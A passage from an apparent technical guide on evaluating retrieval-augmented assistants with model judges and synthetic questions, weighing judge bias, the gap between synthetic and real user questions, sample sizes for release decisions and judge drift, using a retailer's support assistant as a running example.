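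Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them 74 percent of the time against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned furthest towards other models' answers, choosing its own 19 percent of the time against a baseline of 42 percent.

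For these figures, two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good, so the test for bias in synthetic labels itself relies on synthetic labels, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Three experts who sorted 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the models' classification of pairs 79.8 percent of the time, on cases chosen to be difficult. A score near zero also doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7 percent of pairs, and other models' answers equally rarely, because its verdict almost always changed when the order did.

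If the retailer's assistant and judge use the same model, the team can't assume that the judge's score is too high. Yang and colleagues reduced judges' bias toward their own answers by 31.5 percent on average by having them compare answers on five qualities and choose the answer that won on most of them. Using another company's model as the judge should remove any such bias, but a new judge that doesn't know the shop's rules will still pass replies that get them wrong.

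### Relevance marks in search competitions

Search researchers are also short of labels. At TREC, a long-running series of competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, research groups run their search systems on the same questions and documents. Human assessors then mark which of the returned passages are relevant. Tools such as UMBRELA use a language model instead, so that many more passages can be labelled.

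The labelling model has an advantage over the search system it marks because it reads one question and one passage at a time, with as much computing time as the organisers will pay for, while the search system has to choose quickly among millions of passages. But many search systems now use a language model as a last step to sort the best few results. If a system uses the labelling model for this, the advantage disappears, and the model is in effect marking its own rankings.

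Suppose staff at the retailer consider help pages A, B and C relevant to a question, but the labelling model picks A, B and D. A system that uses the same model to rank its results returns A, B and D, and the model gives it full marks. A better system returns A, B and C, and gets two out of three. No system can score higher than one that copies the labelling model's choices, even if its results are more useful to people. Georgian AI Lab's *Evaluating Retrieval Without Ground Truth* attributes a similar objection to Soboroff, who argued in 2025 that using a model's relevance labels limits an evaluation to that model's own level of performance. The lab, which favours using such judges, accepts that this is an important concern when a team treats the labels as absolute truth.

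A synthetic ranking can closely match the human one overall and still put the best systems in the wrong order. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a synthetic ranking of 75 systems is perfect except that it reverses the top five, only 10 of the 2,775 pairs are in the wrong order and tau is still 0.99, but the best system has dropped to fifth place. The top systems are also the most likely to be as good as the labelling model or to use it themselves. Organisers who want to know which system is best therefore need human labels for the leading few, even if a model can rank the other 70.

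## Whether scores on synthetic questions hold for real users

A synthetic test can be misleading because some labels are wrong, as when the judge passes a reply that misstates the returns policy, or because it includes questions that no customer would ask, even if their labels are right. Calibration samples and corrections such as prediction-powered inference address only wrong labels.

Suppose the retailer had no log of customer requests and tested its assistant on 10,000 questions that a model wrote from the help pages. The judge passes 92 percent of the replies, staff label a random 100 as a calibration sample, and correcting the judge's score with those labels lowers it to 88 percent. If staff labeled all 10,000 replies, they would also get about 88 percent. If the assistant correctly answers only 76 percent of the questions customers ask, staff can't find that 12-point gap by labeling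 more of these replies, because all of them answer synthetic questions.

As with judge bias, synthetic questions still rank several versions of a system correctly if the error in the scores is about the same for each version. Whether it is seems to depend on what differs between the versions.

### Rankings of search settings and of answering models

Van Elburg and colleagues ranked RAG systems on human and synthetic questions from four collections. SQuAD and ASQA are public and based on Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions, and ASQA's are deliberately ambiguous. The other two collections contain real questions that users asked assistants inside the software company Pega, one about a product called Launchpad and one about sales. Each collection supplied 94 to 100 human questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each, which the researchers chose not to filter.

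In one experiment, four versions of a system used the same answering model but different search settings. They fetched at most one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. The synthetic and human rankings agreed fairly well. Averaged over the four collections, Kendall's tau was 0.84 when BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, compared the answers with the references, and 0.67 with two other measures, one of shared wording and one of similar meaning. Four versions make six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that one pair is in the wrong order. This ranking was easy to recover, though, because versions with more passages usually did better.

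Tau was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether search puts the relevant passages first. On synthetic questions, the top passage was usually enough, so every version scored well. On most of the human sets, the version limited to one passage clearly did worse. A team that looked only at this measure could have concluded that its assistant needed only one passage.

The other experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five answering models. The synthetic and human rankings often disagreed, and some taus were negative. GPT-4o was one of the five models and had also written the synthetic references, so they may have favoured its style. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that ignore the references, so the questions must explain part of the disagreement. The human sets weren't neutral either, because the reference answers in the Pega collections began as the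 deployed assistant's replies, which an expert then edited.

A larger test also supports using synthetic questions to compare search systems. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) ranked 31 systems from a TREC competition on 51 real questions and again on 31 synthetic ones, and the two rankings agreed with a tau of 0.82. Professional assessors had first discarded about two thirds of the 97 model-written questions, so this is evidence for questions that experts have selected. The assessors also marked which passages were relevant. When only the passage used to write each synthetic question counted as relevant, tau fell to 0.16.

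Both studies found that systems scored higher on synthetic questions than on human ones. A team can cautiously use synthetic questions to choose between search settings, but shouldn't use them to choose an answering model or predict how often customers will get a correct reply.

### What students in Warsaw asked

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) measured the gap between scores on synthetic and real questions for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a mathematics faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

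| | Synthetic | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources that the questions draw on | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions that the top three sources answer | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions without a single static source | 0% | 49% |

The generator spread its questions across the whole collection, while students repeatedly asked about a few topics. A typical student question was "Session end date?" Class schedules accounted for 27 percent of student questions but only 8.3 percent of synthetic ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5 percent of student questions and none of the 1,851 synthetic ones.

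Kucia and Gawlik could test search on only 165 of the student questions, because the other 157 depended on the student's own circumstances, needed live data or were too vague to match to one document. For those 165, they counted how often the right source appeared in the top five results.

| Search method | Synthetic | Students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
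| By meaning, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Adding keyword search gave the best result on synthetic questions but no benefit on students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe the ranking as inverted, but the student scores differ by only three questions out of 165, and each has a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so they are effectively tied. Either way, a team that trusted the synthetic result would have chosen a search that takes eight times as long as the fastest one and finds no more of what students need.

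The students' questions were concentrated on so few pages that a program could ignore the question, return the five most requested pages every time, and score 54.5 percent, as good as the best search. On the synthetic questions, the same method scores 23.3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, since nobody knows before launch which pages will be requested most.

Generating more synthetic questions doesn't close the gap. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 synthetic questions and rescored the combined search on each. The search averaged 89.6 percent and never scored below 82.4 percent. A subset of that size covered 93 percent of the topics in the full synthetic set, so adding more questions covered more documents but hardly any new topics.

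Search did worse on students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared, so the mix of topics doesn't fully explain the difference either. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page.

The study covered one faculty, used one question generator on its default settings, and collected student questions through a survey instead of live use. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Several questions from the same student also aren't independent, so the true margins of error are wider. The labelling could also explain part of the gap. One annotator chose a single correct source for each student question, but a question like "Timetable?" might have several good sources, and the search got no credit for finding the others. A synthetic question fits its source more closely because a model wrote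 it from that source.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the opposite pattern for keyword search in a study of the Danish National Encyclopedia. It tested 1,000 real queries and three synthetic sets of the same size. Real users mostly typed a topic, such as "human anatomy" in Danish, which keywords match well. Adding keyword search to search by meaning raised the share of real queries that returned any source from 62.6 to 72.2 percent. A slower method, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that answer, reached 86.4 percent.

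The slower method therefore beat the combined search by 14.2 points on real queries, but by 32.9 points on synthetic keyword queries. Hussain and Nielbo report a larger contrast, saying that over 90 percent of synthetic queries seem to need a language model's help, compared with 27.8 percent of real ones. But those two figures seem to measure different things, since the rule that gives 27.8 percent would give roughly 40 percent for the synthetic keyword queries. Synthetic queries still made keyword search look worse than it was in Denmark, but they made it look better than it was in Warsaw, so a team can't correct for the error by assuming it always runs in the same direction.

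### Whether model-written questions are easier

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests that people had written to be hard for language models. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, and DROP asks for calculations with the numbers in a passage. After they had revised the instructions several times, one of them judged 72.8 percent of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the new DROP questions valid. They then asked 16 language researchers which questions followed the original guidelines better. On both tests, the researchers chose the model-written questions slightly more often than the human-written ones, with many ties on DROP.

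Five models then answered the questions in both versions of each test. The model-written versions included only valid and unambiguous questions. The CondaQA columns show accuracy in percent. The DROP columns show an F1 score out of 100, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
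| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the model-written questions. The order of the models was identical on the two versions of DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first, and tau between the two rankings is −0.2. Some of that reordering is probably chance, since the model-written CondaQA set had about 59 questions and each score has a margin of error of around 10 points.

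The large gap on DROP is less convincing because the small human sample seems to have been unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human questions from the same test, almost its score on the model-written ones. Gill and colleagues also kept a model-written question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which may have removed some of the harder ones. On a stricter CondaQA score, which requires a correct answer to the same question for four slightly different passages, three models did better on the model-written version and two did worse. Model-written questions are probably easier overall, but these data don't establish by how much.

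In the preference test, experts who read the questions side by side saw little wrong with the model-written ones, so the retailer's staff probably won't notice that synthetic questions are too easy when they review them for errors.

The human questions in CondaQA were also longer than the model's, averaging 27 words against 18, whereas in Warsaw the human questions were shorter. Crowdworkers setting a difficult test write longer questions than students looking up a date, so a question isn't realistic just because a human wrote it.

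### Asking people before launch

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch. The way the team asks for them strongly affects the questions it gets. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) collected search queries for the car marketplace Autotrader from nine people (*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*). Queries averaged 15.0 words when people first read a description of a buyer's needs, and 9.5 words when they wrote freely. Queries from live users of the site averaged 4.8 words. Nearly half of the live queries had one or two words, compared with 0.4 percent of those from the nine people.

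Before Airbnb launched a search that accepts ordinary language, its researchers described a trip to survey participants and asked what they would type into a search box. The 500 queries the researchers kept averaged 7.2 words, compared with 4.4 for 7,165 real queries (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *CASTLE*).

Asking people for questions they have recently had, as the Warsaw survey did, is probably better than describing an imaginary situation to them. The retailer may not need a survey if it has customer emails or a search box on its website, although people might word things differently for an assistant.

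A small set of real questions is worth collecting even though its score has a wide margin of error. In the example at the start of this section, 10,000 synthetic questions gave a score that was 12 points too high. A sample of 100 real questions would give an unbiased score with a margin of error of about 8 points, provided the people who supply the questions resemble the retailer's customers.

### Using real questions to guide the generator

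A team can also give the labelling model real questions as *seeds* to imitate. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The last column is a KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of synthetic query lengths differs from the real one. It is zero if the two match perfectly and very large if the generator rarely produces lengths that are common among real users' queries.

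| Queries | Average words | One or two words | Length divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.4 | 34.9% | 0 |
| Survey | 7.2 | 15.6% | 0.15 |
| Generated, with survey queries as examples | 6.0 | 0% | 9.33 |
| Generated by CASTLE from survey queries | 6.2 | 3.9% | 1.01 |
| Generated by CASTLE from real queries | 5.5 | 8.1% | 0.75 |

Showing the model examples helped little on its own, because nearly all of its queries were about six words long. CASTLE, Airbnb's own method, also gives the model two listings from one search, usually one that a guest booked and one that the guest passed over, and asks for a query that suits the first better. Most of its prompts tell the model to follow a seed's structure or style, and some ask for unusual queries. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped most. Even so, the survey queries were much closer in length to real queries than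 any the model generated from them. The retailer should therefore include its real questions in the test and not use them only as seeds.

Telling a model what form its queries should take can also make them more realistic. Ventirozos and colleagues had six models write car searches under nine sets of instructions, some of which described a personality or supplied vague adjectives. The four sets that asked for particular forms, such as noun phrases and fragments, produced the searches most like those in live traffic.

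But shorter questions can end up with wrong labels. The researchers trained models to turn these queries into search filters, then examined 927 queries that every trained model got wrong. A panel of three language models judged that 38 to 42 percent of the failed queries from the four sets with instructions about form didn't match the search they were supposed to express, compared with 28 percent from the set that only described a personality. The most common fault was a missing condition. The retailer would have the same problem if a model shortened "Can I return a jacket from the sale?" to "return jacket", because the reference answer about store credit would no longer fit. The support check therefore has to run again after any rewriting like this.

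### Weighting topics by expected traffic

If a test has the wrong mix of topics, the team can keep all the questions and change how much each topic counts. Suppose the retailer estimates the following traffic from its survey.

| Topic | Share of synthetic questions | Share of customers' questions | Assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Returns | 40% | 30% | 85% |
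| Everything else | 40% | 10% | 95% |

The synthetic mix gives a score of 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.4 × 95, or 86 percent. Weighting by the customers' shares instead gives 77 percent. The shares don't need to be exact. If delivery actually made up 50 percent of customers' questions and returns 40 percent, the score would rise by only 1.5 points.

Weighting can also change a ranking. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial assistants on eight types of question. They gave one point for a perfect answer, half a point for an acceptable one and minus one for a wrong one, and reported the average as a percentage. When they weighted the types by how often they occur in real traffic, Copilot Pro's score rose from 50.6 to 60.5 percent. ChatGPT Plus's score rose only from 41.5 to 41.8 percent, and it dropped from third place to last.

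This remedy corrects only the mix of topics. If customers word their delivery questions more vaguely than the model does, the 70 percent score for delivery is too high, and so is the total score. The retailer should also keep the separate score for each topic, since a rare topic such as a product recall can matter out of proportion to its share of traffic.

Making synthetic questions more varied is a poor substitute for knowing what real users ask. Filice and colleagues compared questions from their tool, DataMorgana, with real questions that people had typed into Google. About 36 percent of the real questions shared a run of four words with another question in the set, compared with 53 percent for a model given plain instructions and 14 percent for DataMorgana. DataMorgana's questions were therefore more varied than the real ones.

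### Adding vague and unanswerable questions

Vague questions lower scores, so a test without them overstates the assistant's performance. In *Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (2025), a RAG system refused to answer 26.1 percent of short, search-style questions but 8.9 percent of long, natural ones. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), models answered more questions correctly after another model rewrote the vague ones to be specific. Vagueness can also affect comparisons between systems. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), removing details from requests to research agents generally lowered scores most for the agents that had done best on the complete requests.

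Models can write convincingly vague questions when instructed to. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) tested this on searches by people who only half remember what they are looking for, and generated versions of 100 such searches gave results close to the originals on most measures. For the retailer, deciding what counts as a good reply is harder. If a customer asks "How long do I have to return it?" and sale items have a different deadline, the assistant should either ask which kind of item it is or give both deadlines, and the reference answer has to allow for either reply. Current systems tend to guess when a question is underspecified. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) found consistently low scores on such questions, even though models had become much better at handling unanswerable ones.

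The way a team makes its unanswerable questions determines how hard they are. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) used an easy version of the task, pairing questions with five irrelevant documents, and three models recognised that the answer was missing in 94 to over 99 percent of cases. Deleting a passage from the help pages, as suggested earlier, makes a harder test, because search still finds pages on similar subjects. The Warsaw survey points to another kind of unanswerable question that the retailer would certainly get, such as "Where is my parcel?", which no help page can answer.

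Suppose the help pages don't answer a fifth of customers' questions. If the assistant is right on 90 percent of the answerable questions and correctly declines 60 percent of the unanswerable ones, its overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84 percent. The team needs to see the two scores separately, because an assistant that declined everything would score 100 percent on the unanswerable questions. It also needs a rule for replies that decline and then answer anyway, which *MARO* (2026) counts as a separate category.

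### Comparing the two sets of questions

The retailer can check its synthetic questions against even a small set of real ones before running the assistant. It can compare the two sets by question length, the share of each topic, the help pages they draw on, and how many questions have no answer. Comparing length needs no labelling, but for the rest somebody has to sort the real questions by topic and match each to a help page, which takes an afternoon for 100 questions.

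Small samples differ by chance, so the team needs to know how large a difference to expect. Kucia and Gawlik measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have the same mix of topics and 1 when they have no topic in common. It was 0.203 between the synthetic and student questions, but averaged 0.016 between random subsets of 165 synthetic questions and the full synthetic set. A team can instead apply the usual margin of error to each topic. If delivery makes up 25 percent of customers' questions, its share in a sample of 100 will usually be between about 17 and 33 percent, so a synthetic share of 5 percent is cause for concern but 30 percent is not.

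Airbnb runs a check like this on every daily batch of about 10,000 generated queries and sets aside any batch whose query lengths differ too much from those of the seeds. Before launch, the seeds came from the survey, so a batch could pass the check and still be wordier than real traffic. Wei and colleagues describe a plan to add as many as 200 real queries a week to the seeds after launch, sampled by length so that very short ones are included.

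## Deciding on a release with synthetic labels

Before testing, the retailer set a release rule that at least 75 percent of its assistant's replies must be correct. After correction with the human labels, its best estimate is 77.2 percent, plus or minus 7.2 points, so the true rate could be above or below 75 percent. But a team uses the same labels for several other decisions before a release, and most of them require less of the labels.

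### What each decision demands of the labels

A judge only has to do better than chance to help staff find failures worth reading. In the calibration sample, 12 of the 16 replies that the judge failed were actually bad, compared with 24 of the 100 replies overall. At those rates, staff would find about 30 bad replies in 40 that the judge failed, but only about 10 in a random 40. Because the judge passes half of the bad replies, each batch should also include some randomly chosen replies, as hamel.dev advises.

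A *regression* is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. To catch regressions, hamel.dev recommends a small fixed set of examples, often 100 or more, that covers the main features, past bugs and known edge cases. The team reruns the set after each change and reads every reply whose verdict went from correct to incorrect. The judge's average bias hardly matters here, but the judge has to detect the fault. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each bad reply, it would almost certainly flag at least one of ten. But ten replies with the same fault will probably get the same verdict, so the team should keep an old bad reply for every known fault and confirm that the judge marks it incorrect.

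Choosing between two versions requires a judge that is equally accurate on both. Such a judge multiplies a real gain by p + q − 1 (0.447 for the retailer's judge), as explained earlier, so the measured gain is smaller but has the same sign. Equal accuracy is a reasonable assumption when a change doesn't affect the style of the replies, as is usually the case with a repair to the search index, but a poor one when the new version writes shorter or friendlier replies or uses a model from another family.

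A small difference in the judge's accuracy between versions can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a judge passes 90 percent of the old version's good outputs but 87 percent of the new version's, and fails 95 percent of bad outputs from either. The new version is 65 percent correct, up 2 points from the old one, but its score from the judge is 0.25 points lower (0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25). With the retailer's judge, a smaller drop in the pass rate for good replies could hide a larger gain. If a new version raised accuracy from 76 to 80 percent, a drop of 2.2 points would hide the whole gain.

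For changes like these, staff have to look at both versions. Often the easiest way is to show them two replies to the same request without revealing which version produced each. Suppose they prefer the new reply in 35 of 100 pairs and the old one in 15, and see no difference in 50. If neither version were more likely to be preferred, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. *SkillChain* (2026) tested a shopping assistant with both a judge and blind human comparisons. For one category of open-ended requests, the judge's results showed almost no gain, but people strongly preferred the new version.

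A claim about the absolute level of quality needs the most evidence, because there is no second version whose label bias could cancel out that of the first. It requires a random sample of human labels, replies to realistic requests, and a margin of error narrow enough to support the claim.

### Does 77.2 percent meet a 75 percent rule?

The retailer's interval runs from 70.0 to 84.4 percent. If the assistant were exactly 75 percent correct, the estimate would still be 77.2 percent or higher about 27 percent of the time, so the evidence that it is more than 75 percent correct is weak.

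If the estimate stays the same, the team has to shrink the margin from 7.2 points to 2.2 to bring the lower end of the interval above 75. That takes nearly 11 times as many labels. The table shows how many human labels the team needs with judges of different quality. As before, ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the staff's, and each label costs $5.

| Judge | Human labels for a 2.2-point margin | Cost |
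|---|---|---|
| None | 1,450 | $7,250 |
| ρ² = 0.27 (the retailer's) | 1,100 | $5,500 |
| ρ² = 0.4 | 920 | $4,600 |
| ρ² = 0.6 | 630 | $3,150 |
| ρ² = 0.8 | 330 | $1,650 |

Even with 1,100 labels, an assistant that really is 77.2 percent correct would miss the target about half the time, because about half of all samples of that size would give a lower estimate. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the team would need about 2,300 labels. The rule as applied here is strict, though, because a 95 percent interval leaves only a 2.5 percent risk of passing an assistant that is exactly 75 percent correct. A team that accepts a 5 percent risk would need about 760 labels at the same estimate, provided it chooses that risk before seeing the results.

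The retailer has four options:

- *Label more.* Another 1,000 labels cost about $5,000 and take 83 hours. This is the most direct route, and no customer sees a bad reply in the meantime.
- *Improve the judge.* Going from a ρ² of 0.27 to 0.6 would save about 470 labels, or $2,350, if the team can manage it. But if it uses the present 100 labels to do so, it has to collect 630 new ones.
- *Release to a few users.* The team gives the assistant to a small random share of customers and labels what happens. The labels then describe live traffic, but some customers get wrong answers.
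- *Lower the claim.* The present data support "about 70 percent or better". That is an honest statement, but it doesn't satisfy the rule, and a rule that moves to fit the result isn't much of a rule.

Suppose customers send 10,000 requests a week and the assistant answers 5 percent of them in a limited release. Over four weeks it answers 2,000, of which about 460 will be wrong if the estimate is right. Having staff label a random 1,000 of these replies costs the same as labelling 1,000 before release, so the choice depends on how much harm 460 wrong replies would do. The limited release is better for a shop where a typical mistake costs at most the price of a jacket, but a pharmacy should label replies before release.

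The retailer should also decide in advance how the trial ends. It could expand the release if the lower end of the live interval is above 75 percent, withdraw the assistant if the upper end is below 75 percent, and otherwise keep the release small and collect more labels. If staff check the result every day and stop at the first good result, they will pass a poor assistant far more often than they would expect from the margin. They should check once, at the end, or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

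An average can also hide the failures that matter most. hamel.dev suggests reporting separate pass rates for failures that should block a release and failures the team can tolerate. An invented refund policy belongs in the first group, and a missing greeting belongs in the second.

### Does every model call need its own evaluation?

Arize's *The Definitive Guide to LLM App Evaluation*, which contains the one-percent claim, also says that evaluation with synthetic labels is truly useful only if it covers every call an application makes to a model. Suppose the retailer's assistant calls a model three times, to rewrite the customer's message as a search query, pick a help page from the results, and write the reply.

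A customer asks, "Can I send back the jacket I got in the sale?" The first call shortens this to "return jacket", dropping "sale". The second picks the page on full-price returns, which is the best match for that query. The third summarises the page accurately and produces a reply promising a cash refund. A judge given only the input and output of each call separately would fail the first call and pass the other two, although the customer got a wrong answer.

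If the three calls each succeed 92 percent of the time, independently of one another, and a good reply needs all three to succeed, the system is right only 0.92³, or 78 percent, of the time. Reporting only the separate scores would make the system look better than it is. The real rate can be higher than 78 percent because a later call sometimes repairs an earlier mistake, for example when the search returns both pages and the last call uses the right one. It can also be lower, because all three calls can pass their own tests while the reply still fails, for example when the customer asked two questions and no test checks that the system answered both.

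Labelling each step is also inefficient if the goal is an overall score. With 100 human labels for each of the three steps, the product of the scores has a margin of 7.8 points. Labelling 100 final replies gives a margin of 8.1 points with a third of the labels, and doesn't require assuming that the steps are independent. Validating a judge for each step would cost more. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure, so two types in each of three steps would take 600 to 1,200 labels, or $3,000 to $6,000 at the same price per label.

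hamel.dev's own advice is to judge the final result first and look at individual steps once it's clear which tasks fail. The retailer's staff have already found 24 bad replies. They can go back through the logs of those 24 and note the first step that went wrong, which takes about two hours at five minutes each. If 14 failures start with the rewritten query, six with the choice of page and four with the reply, the query step deserves a judge and the others can wait. If a step calls a tool, a program can often check it instead.

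Arize is right that a team needs to see inside the system to repair it. That is a reason to log every call, but a much weaker reason to build and validate a judge for each call.

### How synthetic labels wear out

A judge that was accurate enough in October may not be in March, even if nobody has touched its instruction.

Repeated tuning against one judge is the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the assistant, all of them 76 percent correct, and the judge's bias varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest judge score will appear, on average, 3.7 points above the average of the 20. Running more requests doesn't help, because the engineers have selected the version that the judge overrates most. They can spot the problem when the judge score keeps rising but accuracy measured by human labels on fresh replies stays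 flat. How fast this happens is unclear. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested six rounds of revision and detected no moderate or large effect specific to the judge, but they didn't test longer optimisation in which the system remembers earlier attempts. The retailer can protect itself by having staff label a fresh random sample of replies from the version it chooses.

Replacing the judge model can do more damage in a single day. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set, but the difference on ordinary proposals could have been chance. The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was the worst. The new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent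 of the proposals in the old version's top 30 percent dropped out of that group. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a team that read a few of them would not have noticed the problem. The scores did not collapse this way when the same two versions judged code reviews, so a team has to test a new judge on the team's own task.

If the new judge changes only the average score, the team can adjust for it. If it ranks outputs differently, the team has to mark the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls before switching. The retailer could run both judges on its 100 labelled replies for no more than $1.50 at the prices given earlier. Newer judges aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy in any of nine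 comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model family.

New kinds of output can also make a judge less accurate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, to pick the correct one of two answers to hard mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models that were right 17 to 26 percent of the time. When the judges were tested on answers from stronger models, which were right 42 to 50 percent of the time, the accuracy of all nine fell, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead of the older models' answers raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

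The judges lost more accuracy on new questions. Singh and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on fresh answers to training problems with their accuracy on problems they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. They also continued training three of the old judges on newer answers, which reduced the loss on stronger models' answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

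The retailer's judge follows a written instruction and has had no such training, so these numbers don't apply directly to it. A similar problem could still arise when the assistant moves to a stronger model whose mistakes are harder to spot, or when the shop starts offering exchanges. Staff would then overturn more of the judge's verdicts.

hamel.dev recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 a week in between, with a focus on unusual ones. Since the correction needs random ones, a workable schedule for the retailer has two parts:

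- Staff label 20 random replies every week. This takes under two hours, costs $100, and yields a new sample of 100 every five weeks.
- Staff label 100 new replies at once before any release that depends on the score, and after any change to the assistant's model, the judge or the shop's main policies.

Twenty labels a week are too few to catch a sudden fault, but the judge's uncorrected score can serve as an alarm. If the assistant's accuracy fell by 10 points and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's pass rate would fall by about 4.5 points. That drop would be clearly visible in a thousand replies. Staff can then read a sample to find out whether the assistant or the judge has changed.

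The questions also become outdated. Arize's *The definitive guide to LLM evaluations* advises refreshing synthetic datasets regularly and comparing them with real data. Scores on the refreshed set aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so the team should also run the previous version of the assistant on the new questions.

### From the test to real customers

After release, staff label a random sample of live replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares the result with the pre-release estimate and the release rule. Suppose staff mark 68 percent of 200 live replies correct, with a margin of 6.5 points. That is 9.2 points below the pre-release estimate of 77.2 percent, but the margin on the difference is √(7.2² + 6.5²), or 9.7 points, so chance could explain the drop. Even so, the upper end of the live interval is only 74.5 percent, so the assistant is failing the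 release rule whether or not anything has changed since the test.

Some live failures can't appear in a test on saved requests. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support assistants at the bank Nubank. Customer satisfaction rose with all five, but for one, the share of cases that customers settled without a human agent fell slightly because requests to the model sometimes failed.

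Correct replies may also do less for customers than the team hopes. Teams usually check this with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares what they do. Schultzberg used 183 such tests of headlines from the news site Upworthy to see whether a judge's scores predicted the results. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, while the tests had measured how often people clicked. After correction for random noise, differences in the judge's scores explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in the live results. The judge's ratings were consistent, but clarity isn't what makes people click. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately, so the case shows how poorly a precise score can predict a live result, but not how often this happens.

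Nubank's experience was much better. Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between offline scores and live results. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested new versions of Nubank's assistants on simulated customers and gave real customers only those that met a criterion set beforehand. In an A/B test, one model chosen this way raised the share of cases settled without a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The paper also reports similar scores for simulated and real conversations across four versions, but the same judge scored both sets, so this supports the simulation more than the judge. Versions that fail the offline test never reach customers, so nobody knows how many good ones it rejects.

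Schultzberg proposes a rule for when a team can skip the A/B test. The team collects past changes that have both an offline and a live result, and estimates how well the offline result predicts the live one. It then releases a change without a test only if the chance that the change fails to help is below a limit, such as 10 percent. In a worked example with a support assistant, offline gains explain 60 percent of the variation in live gains. The team can release changes that score at least 2.94 points higher offline and drop those that score at least 3.02 points lower. Only 20 percent of changes meet either threshold, and the rest still need an A/B test. Estimating the relationship well can take a couple of hundred past changes, which few teams have.

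A team that releases changes on offline scores alone also stops learning whether those scores still predict anything. To address this, Schultzberg proposes picking some of the approved changes at random and A/B testing them.

### What a report of the score must state

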